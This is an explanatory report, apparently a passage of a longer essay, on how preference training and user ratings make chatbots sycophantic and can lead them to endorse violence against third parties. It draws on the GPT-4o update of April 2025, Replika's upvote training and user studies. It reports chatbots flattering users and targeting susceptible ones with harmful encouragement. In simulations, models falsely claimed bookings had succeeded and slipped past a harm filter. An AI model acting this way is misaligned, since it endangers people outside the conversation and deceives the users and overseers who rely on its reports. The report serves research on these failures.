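These biases don't fully cancel out. But even without a representative sample, the logs and tests show that several widely used chatbots have encouraged or assisted violence after a user made his intentions clear, and that models differ a lot in how they respond to the same messages.

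### A tiny share of a billion users

OpenAI, which has data on ordinary users that outside researchers lack, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 people a week.

Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so this is not a count of dangerous users. If one in 1,000 of them told the chatbot in a given week that they wanted to hurt a particular person, that would be 700 people. If the chatbot encouraged one in 20 of those, it would encourage 35 people a week, or about 1,800 a year. At the one-in-three rate from the logs, it would encourage more than 230 a week. Only the 0.07% in this example is a real estimate, and the result depends heavily on the guesses. But the example shows how a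 chatbot could answer almost everyone well and still encourage many people to hurt someone.

The estimate also leaves out anyone whose anger is unrelated to psychosis, as J.F.'s apparently was. OpenAI's number is also uncertain. Moore and colleagues point out that the automated tools developers rely on to classify chats can miss a user who speaks in euphemisms. The tools also raise false alarms. Of the 133 flagged messages in Moore and colleagues' own study, 51 turned out not to be violent thoughts.

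To measure how often chatbots encourage violence, people would have to read the replies to a random sample of users who express violent thoughts. Only the chatbot companies can draw that sample. Moore and colleagues recommend that the companies share anonymized records with independent researchers, including borderline conversations that led to no reported harm. Those records would include cases in which a user said he wanted to hurt someone and the chatbot talked him out of it, which are missing from the cases found through support groups and lawsuits.

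## How user approval shapes what a chatbot says

When researchers replayed the same troubled conversations to different models, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence far more often than GPT-4o. OpenAI made both models, so the gap must come from how the company built and trained them. Preference training is one likely source of such differences. Its fairly simple mathematics shows how the safety of someone outside the conversation may or may not affect a chatbot's replies.

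### From ratings to rewards

A reward model gives each reply a number, r, called its reward. Developers usually connect these numbers to people's choices with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in reward into a probability. If two replies have equal rewards, the formula predicts an even split. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time, A's reward has to be about 1.39 higher than B's for the formula to match. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

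Developers then train the chatbot itself to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the chatbot's reply probabilities move away from those it had before this stage. Without the penalty, the chatbot could start producing strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. In the best possible solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

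Suppose a man is furious with his sister and the model has only two possible replies, one endorsing his plan to hurt her and one challenging it. The starting model endorses the plan 10% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement 80% of the time. The trained model endorses the plan 31% of the time when the penalty weight β is 1, 64% when it is 0.5, and 97% when it is 0.25. The raters' preferences stay the same, but with a weaker penalty, training moves the model further toward the reply they prefer, so a chatbot can end up much more one-sided than the people who rated it.

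A similar rule applies to real models, even though they can write countless replies. If the replies that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards, training makes endorsement more common. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) credits Shapira and colleagues with a formal account of this rule.

Neither formula includes the sister's safety, so it can affect the result only through the ratings or a separate rule, such as a penalty for endorsing violence. A paid rater with good instructions may well consider her safety, but if the rater is her brother, his rating reflects it only as much as he cares about it when he clicks.

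### Adding an assault to the score

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let users rate a single reply instead of choosing between two. The simplest score based on these ratings is the share of users who approve of a reply. The invented example below compares two replies to users who describe a plan to hurt someone. It assumes that endorsing the plan causes one extra assault per 1,000 conversations, and that one assault cancels out 1,000 approvals.

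| Reply | Approval | Added risk × weight | Score from approval alone | Score including the assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the plan | 70% | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Challenges the plan | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Judged on approval alone, the endorsement wins. Once the assault counts, it loses by a wide margin. In general, the challenging reply scores higher whenever

added risk × weight of the harm > approval gap

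The approval gap here is 0.2, so the two replies would score equally if an assault were weighted at only 200 approvals. Few people would accept an assault in exchange for 1,000 approvals, so a realistic weight would be far higher. The added risk is the difference in risk between the two replies, because challenging a user also carries some risk, for instance if he leaves for a more agreeable chatbot.

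The risk of violence is hard to estimate from user ratings because a user rates a reply within seconds, while an assault may follow days or weeks later. Eight days before he entered the castle grounds, Chail told Sarai he meant to assassinate the Queen, so no rating he gave that day could have reflected what he did later. Developers have to learn about the danger from other sources.

An assault penalty would also do little about ordinary quarrels. If endorsing a typical complaint about a sister adds a one-in-ten-million risk of assault, the penalty at the same weight is 0.0001, and endorsing the complaint still scores much higher. To stop a chatbot from endorsing every such complaint, developers would have to penalize smaller and more common harms, such as a ruined relationship, or forbid the chatbot from judging people when it has heard only one side.

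### Replika's upvotes

Luka, the company behind Replika, trained its model directly on replies that users had approved. The most detailed account is a set of slides from around 2021 by Denis Fedorenko, an engineer at Luka, titled *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How We Gave Up the OpenAI API"). The app then had more than ten million registered users, who sent more than ten million messages a day. Luka had been paying to use GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and wanted its own model.

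Luka's engineers took GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-3, and trained it on Twitter conversations. They also trained it on GPT-3's earlier replies that users had upvoted. Fedorenko calls the share of upvotes the target metric, and his charts of it run from 65% to 85%. This method doesn't need a reward model, because the chatbot learns to imitate replies that people liked. Like the more elaborate method that uses one, it leaves out the views of people outside the conversation, because only users can rate the replies.

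The software generated ten candidate replies to each user message. Fedorenko doesn't explain how it picked one. Ranking them by predicted upvotes would have been an obvious choice for a company with that target, but whether the company did this is unconfirmed.

He also says the engineers limited the length of the model's input and output because 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words) were enough. If the model that played Sarai had the same limit, it could have received only the last few lines of the conversation when Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. This would help explain how Sarai could tell him on December 11 that his purpose was to live, and six days later that killing the Queen was wise. However, no public evidence shows which model wrote Sarai's replies, or what other information about Chail the software gave it.

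In Luka's April 2023 blog post, the Replika team acknowledged that when users upvote replies that agree with them, the model "may start agreeing too much with users' statements." It could then respond positively to statements that came from negative emotions. The team also wrote that the chatbot might agree with a user who typed "I'm not good enough." Upvotes explain this example less well, since few people would upvote such a reply. The team attributed the agreement to the model taking words at face value.

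The Replika team also said in the post that it had written several hundred model answers on difficult subjects and trained the chatbot on them, partly so that it would not condone violence. The post dates this safety work to 2022, after Chail's arrest, and the team said it worked reasonably well "in short contexts."

Luka handled suicide more carefully than violence. Its software sorted messages into five categories, including self-harm, and answered self-harm messages with replies staff had selected in advance. Violence toward other people had no category. A user who feared he might hurt someone could press a crisis button, but it showed him a suicide hotline. If Luka used a similar system in December 2021, it would help explain why Sarai objected only to Chail's own death.

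### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with newer data, changes to memory, and an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model reached all ChatGPT users on April 25 and was so agreeable that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions."

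OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards that measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check." In terms of the worked example, approval may have counted for more while the penalty for a bad endorsement stayed the same.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said each of the changes may have contributed. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model without it and compare the two. Neither of its public accounts reports such a test.

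The accounts also leave unclear how new the practice was. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, while the later one presents the reward as new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the later account to mean this was the first such reward. He thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

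In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If optimizing for approval caused the fault, the fault was likely to look like an improvement in a trial that measured approval. The company's safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, so they would not cover a chatbot that agreed with a sincere but deluded man such as Soelberg. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

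Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. The company trusted the favorable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later called a mistake. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

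Soelberg's conversations reportedly turned to his mother in July, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew the April update and restored what it called a more balanced version. The update therefore can't explain the replies that portrayed her as a spy and a poisoner, unless some of its changes returned in a later release.

### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation to show what can happen when a chatbot is trained only to win users' approval. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations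 with the trained version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

In one group of scenarios, users told a chatbot therapist that they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs, stealing or being violent, and gave positive ratings if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them and offered advice on how to do it. In another group, the ticket-booking software failed and users reacted badly to hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking.

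These results are a little less surprising than they sound, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would like. A model trained on user approval will presumably learn to encourage violence if users reward it for doing so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most real people wouldn't praise a therapist for encouraging violence, so they ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the other 98% rewarded good advice.

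The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% while generally giving the others appropriate advice. It could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with background on the user, and the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The researchers report that the effect persisted when the background didn't reveal these traits.

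An average approval rating can hide the fact that a chatbot encourages a few users to harm others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can recognize the 20 and encourages only them gets all 1,000. If a company tested this third chatbot as a replacement for the first and watched only the total, it would see approval rise by about 2% and might release it, although the whole increase comes from encouraging 20 people to do something harmful.

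A companion or assistant with a memory may have notes on which users are lonely, which call it a best friend and which react badly to disagreement, and it could use these notes to distinguish between them. A paid rater is harder to target because the chatbot normally has no information about the person who will judge its reply. Training on users' own ratings can therefore teach a chatbot to target particular users, a danger that training on paid raters' choices mostly avoids, even if both groups like agreement.

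The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### Safety data and filters

In the first of two remedies they tried, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even without the safety examples, those tests often missed the harm. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. General tests probably don't contain the cues that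 trigger the behavior.

The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that training would not reinforce that behavior. The filter often helped, although none of its four versions was clearly best. In the booking scenarios, it stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of traveling, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter was less likely to catch this.

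Some harmful behavior also remained in the therapy scenarios, even though the filter had left only borderline conversations in the training data. This is a serious problem for third parties, because replies that affirm a grievance often look borderline. A filter for approval of violence would not have removed the published replies about Soelberg's mother, and if he had given them a thumbs-up, training could have reinforced them.

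This was early work on small models with simulated users. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has about three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They argue that a small minority of users like the simulated ones is enough for the problem to arise at real companies. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many such users there are and how strongly their ratings influence a commercial model that is also trained on other rewards.

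*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) considers malicious users whose only access to a model is rating its replies, and warns that their feedback can change what the model tells everyone. In Williams and colleagues' therapy scenarios, the harm was limited to the users whose ratings had caused it. If it can also spread to other users' conversations, a few people who upvote violent replies could endanger someone whom another user wants to hurt.

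*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested existing models with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and participants' decisions had real stakes. The experiments measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behavior changed. Unlike the 2024 study, this one involved real people, but it doesn't show whether training on those participants' approval would have produced the manipulation.

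### Other reasons a chatbot might agree

A chatbot could side with an angry user for reasons that have little to do with ratings. It may be imitating him, because a model trained to predict text easily continues a suspicious conversation with more suspicion. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on feedback and how much is already present after training on text prediction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, likewise says that most of the existing evidence is observational and doesn't separate the possible causes.

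Later training can make a model more agreeable, even if text prediction already inclines it to agree, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT became noticeably more agreeable within days in April 2025, though its users presumably hadn't all changed how they wrote. The simulated therapist also behaved differently after training, though it received the same kinds of messages.

Role-play explains some replies better than user ratings do, and a company may want its characters to take the user's side. The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda* introduces Replika as a place to share private thoughts without fear of judgment. TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that early Replika models were designed to be excessively affectionate to make up for weak technology. The summary misdates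 the Windsor case to 2019 or 2020, so its claim about the early models needs checking against the recording. Role-play explains less about ChatGPT's replies because ChatGPT is an assistant by default, although Soelberg had drawn it into a kind of role as his brother in the Light.

Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation, as GPT-5.4's did when it received more of the earlier messages. This explains why a chatbot's replies might get worse, but not why some chatbots agree at once, as the Nomi companion did. It is also a poor explanation for Replika's replies if the model could read only about 75 words at a time, because thousands of earlier messages can't weaken the safeguards of a model that doesn't receive them. Such a model can, however, easily miss earlier signs that the user is dangerous.

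The last explanation is that people in general like agreement, even when they have no stake in the quarrel. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts evidence of this from 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues. In that research, the human evaluators behind Anthropic's preference data tended to favor replies that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made a chatbot less truthful. The thumbs-up reward works the same way with different raters, so a company could stop using thumbs-up data and still have a sycophantic chatbot.

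*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. Raters pick the better of two replies without recording why, so the reward model can't fully distinguish good replies from merely agreeable ones. The paper is right that more of the same data won't help, since ratings from a million brothers would contain the same bias as ratings from a thousand. But the argument doesn't show that sycophancy has to stay at any particular level. Developers can instruct raters to consider the sister, show them what happened after a conversation, or add a separate rule. OpenAI said its primary reward had been restraining sycophancy before the April update.

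These explanations can all be true of the same reply. One would expect a reply like Sarai's "That's very wise" from a model that had learned from upvoted replies, could process very little of the conversation and was playing a girlfriend. To find out which factor mattered most, someone would have to change them one at a time, and only Luka could have done that with the original system.

### Later fixes and newer models

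After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some models early. These changes address what went wrong in April, when OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than testers' doubts. Whether they protect third parties depends on what the tests cover. A test of whether ChatGPT praises bad business ideas would reveal little about how it responds to a man who thinks his mother is poisoning him.

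OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help a user who, a month later, regrets a quarrel with his sister. It does much less for the sister if he never regrets it, because he still decides whether the reply was good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses a similar idea, training models to promote users' well-being. This would also leave out the sister's wishes, because the choice the report says developers would face is between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection.

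The report also finds that most proposals to train models not to manipulate have mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations. Rewarding true statements can teach a model subtler deception, much as the filter in the booking scenarios did.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a more direct fix: training the model so that it can't agree with users' stances more often than it did at the start, while otherwise keeping it as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced. In the two-reply example, the share of endorsements would stay at one in ten however much raters liked them. That is still too many when the user is planning an assault, so developers would need a separate rule against endorsing violence. The limit could also keep the model from agreeing with users who are right, such as a woman describing a real assault by her husband.

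In the replay experiment, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than older models from the same companies, but Grok 4.20 facilitated violence about as often as the original chatbots. The companies changed many things between versions, so these differences can't show whether better rewards, added rules or some other change made a model safer.

It is less clear how much sycophancy in general has declined in 2026 models, because a model can learn to refuse to support violence and still side with every user who describes a family quarrel. Measuring general sycophancy requires a different kind of test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites 2025 work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models endorsed either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they received. Developers could test every new release this way, giving the model each person's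 account in a separate conversation, and include some quarrels in which one person is planning to hurt the other.

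## What constant agreement does to users in a dispute

Researchers can test how a chatbot's agreement affects people in ordinary quarrels with a roommate, a partner or a sister, but they can't stage assaults. The main study is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which the journal *Science* published in March 2026. It adds a third experiment to the two in the 2025 preprint, for a total of 2,405 participants.

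### How often chatbots side with the user

Before the experiments, Cheng's team sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models from seven developers. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do. Some prompts asked for everyday advice, others came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the rest mentioned harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

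| Prompts | Number | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit disputes in which the community blamed the writer | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful actions, including deception and illegality | 6,560 | Not given | 47% |

The paper's main result is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since that is the average of the 48-point gap for everyday advice and the 51% and 47% in the other two rows.

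Two details make the numbers less dramatic. The human rate for the Reddit disputes is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had blamed, though individual readers may have disagreed. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a 47% endorsement rate would amount to roughly one in ten of all its replies, which is still too many when the user is proposing forgery.

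Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's methods and interpretation in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Cheng and colleagues replied, under the same title, that no single human baseline is perfect because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and they left open whether a user's friends would have agreed more often. Friends may well be as biased as chatbots. If a user describes a dispute with his sister, strangers are the fairer comparison for her because they have no reason to favor him.

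### Three experiments on feeling right

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it live with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved.

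Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the agreeable replies, and gives 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
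| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In the live chat, participants who received agreeable replies felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who received critical ones. The effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people could compare the chatbot's opinion with their memories of a real quarrel. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

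The reply's tone made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling participants that a human had written it. So a chatbot could probably stay warm while disagreeing with a user. In an exploratory analysis, the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's view. This may partly explain their effect, since users who hear only about their own reasons have less cause to apologize.

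Being less willing to apologize isn't always bad. Nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right. A woman whose partner mistreats her may be better off if she stops apologizing to him. But the agreeable chatbot had instructions to take the participant's side whatever had happened, so it would also have reassured participants who were wrong.

### Why users' ratings reward the worse reply

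Participants in the live chat rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher in quality. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

If a developer trained a chatbot on these ratings, the reply that kept the sister from getting an apology would get the better score. Users also can't easily correct for the chatbot's agreement, because it may not look like flattery. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" but attributed them to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It never told him he was right, and the academic language makes the reply sound impartial.

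People still prefer an agreeable chatbot when they can compare it with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 participants briefly talked to three unlabeled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When the researchers asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful.

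Anthropic says that after it changed its training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when users asked for guidance on relationships. The company was measuring its own product, but the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy even though users like it.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

Cheng's experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference between the two came from agreement making people more certain and how much came from disapproval making them doubt themselves. The team didn't include a neutral version because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

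Ibrahim and colleagues tried to solve this problem by having a second model remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them less able to see the other side, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This null result matters because blaming the other person is closer to aggression than withholding an apology. It doesn't contradict Cheng's results, since the two teams measured different things and used different comparisons. But it suggests that some of Cheng's effect may have come from the critical replies, which would mean that a chatbot that pushes back can do good.

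The same team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot 12 times. Those with the agreeable version ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough, and expected that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

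All these effects were small, but the last one could still matter for a third party, because a friend who hears about a quarrel may know the sister and defend her. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who described the same risk. The user thought ChatGPT's approval made people feel justified in distancing themselves from friends who were trying to help, though this is one person's impression.

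### Telling users that the chatbot flatters them

Some proposed laws would require chatbots to display a warning on the screen. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with an agreeable chatbot. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger banner said that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw the stronger banner trusted the chatbot somewhat less, but compared with people who saw no banner, they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

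The stronger warning might still help a little. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a null result only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, and this warning's confidence intervals reach 0.19 for feeling right and 0.17 for willingness to repair. The experiment also isn't a replication of Cheng's main result, because everyone talked to an agreeable chatbot.

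### How repeated agreement can feed a suspicion

Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance that his sister is stealing from their mother. He tells a chatbot, which agrees that her behavior looks suspicious. He treats this agreement as evidence and doubles the odds, and the same thing happens four more times.

| Agreements so far | Odds that she is stealing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
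| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

His arithmetic is correct, but he is wrong about what the agreement is worth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, says:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is stealing ÷ chance of agreement if she isn't)

Doubling the odds would be right if the chatbot agreed 80% of the time when a suspicion was true and 40% of the time when it was false. Five doublings would still require five independent judgments, and asking the same chatbot again doesn't provide them. If the chatbot always agrees, it is equally likely to agree whether the suspicion is true or false. The ratio is then 1, so the probability should stay at 5% however many times he asks.

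One might expect a careful reasoner to notice this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations to test whether that is enough. Their simulated user starts out unsure which of two claims is true and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing between the two claims in proportion to how much she believes each.
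2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks a fact at random and reports it honestly, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule and states an opinion again.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching that certainty takes twelve more misleading facts than correct ones.

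With an impartial chatbot, such spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, the spirals happened half the time. In this model, a fully sycophantic chatbot strengthens whichever opinion the user voices early on, without any intent to mislead her. She then voices that opinion more often, which gives the chatbot more to agree with.

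This user is "ideal" only in that she calculates perfectly, and she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The team also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. She did much better, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still fell into spirals more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, the agreement became obvious and she stopped trusting it. A chatbot that agrees only some of the time can therefore be more dangerous to a wary user than one that always agrees.

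Banning false statements doesn't help enough either. In the model, at least one of the two facts is misleading 64% of the time. A truthful chatbot that picks the fact the user wants to hear can therefore support a false opinion in 64% of the rounds in which she voices it, compared with 40% if it picks at random. For example, it could remind the man that his sister has access to their mother's account and leave out that she pays their mother's bills. In the simulations, banning false statements reduced spirals for the user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial, but didn't eliminate them. For the user who knew about the sycophancy, a truthful chatbot caused more spirals than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truths were harder for her to detect.

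The simulation shows that a person can end up with a false belief this way without being foolish or ill, but not how often this happens. The simulated user can't check a claim with friends, bank statements or anything else, and the researchers chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily. Soelberg's beliefs about his mother's printer fit the pattern, but he may have been ill before he used ChatGPT.

The evidence from real users is mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Among the 105 who used an ordinary GPT model, average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. Random examples forced participants to consider numbers that fit the true rule but not their guess. In the three-week trial, however, participants did not become more certain over time, and users of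 the agreeable chatbot were no more certain than users of the neutral one. This is some evidence against spirals in ordinary users. But the researchers reset the chat history after each conversation and had participants choose from a list of 16 topics, so a single suspicion had little chance to grow.

### Chatbots that correct beliefs and calm disputes

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In experiments published in 2024, Costello and colleagues had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one group and 1.15 in another, far more than corrections usually achieve.

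Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 people to find out why, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect held when the chatbot said it wanted to change the participant's mind, when the researchers framed the exchange as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. It weakened substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. A chatbot can therefore change people's minds without agreeing with them or hiding that it disagrees.

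This is encouraging for users with false beliefs, but private suspicions are harder to correct than public conspiracy theories. A model's training data includes a lot about famous events but nothing about whether a user's sister took money. The model can suggest innocent explanations and ways to check, but these are less persuasive than a refutation. The participants also had to pass attention and writing checks, which probably excluded most people in an acute psychotic episode.

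Chatbots may also be able to calm arguments. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had one of 50 untrained human mediators and some had none. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones did. The evidence that AI mediators helped both sides get more of what they wanted was only marginally significant.

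The participants were playing a game for a small bonus, and professional mediators might have done better than the novices. Other research has found similar results. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review, describes two examples. In research by Tessler and colleagues, AI-assisted discussions improved agreement within groups, and in research by Argyle and colleagues, a language model made political conversations more civil. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tests models as mediators in online flame wars, but it uses simulated users, who may be easier to calm than real ones.

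The AI mediator in the jersey dispute had a large advantage over a chatbot in a private conversation because it had both people's messages and information about what each wanted. It also had instructions to be neutral. A chatbot with only the brother's account could partly compensate by asking him what his sister would say, which would also bring her point of view back into the conversation.

### From a missing apology to violence

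The experiments measured whether people wanted to apologize, not whether they would hurt someone. After a quarrel, most people who feel completely in the right will sulk, complain to friends or stop calling rather than attack anyone.

Some of the studies' findings could still matter in a violent case, because a person considering an attack may hold back if he suspects that he is partly to blame or can imagine the other person's side. Cheng's results suggest that a chatbot's agreement weakens the suspicion of blame. The evidence that it also makes users less likely to imagine the other side is weaker. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person less, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of perspective-taking compared with a neutral chatbot.

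A small average effect could also greatly increase rare behavior. Suppose that people's readiness to hurt someone follows a bell curve and that only those more than four standard deviations above average, about 32 people in a million, act on it. If agreement moved everyone up by a fifth of a standard deviation, that number would more than double, to about 72. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that agreement affects everyone equally. The most dangerous people could be less affected, because they already feel fully justified, or much more affected, because they have nobody else to talk to.

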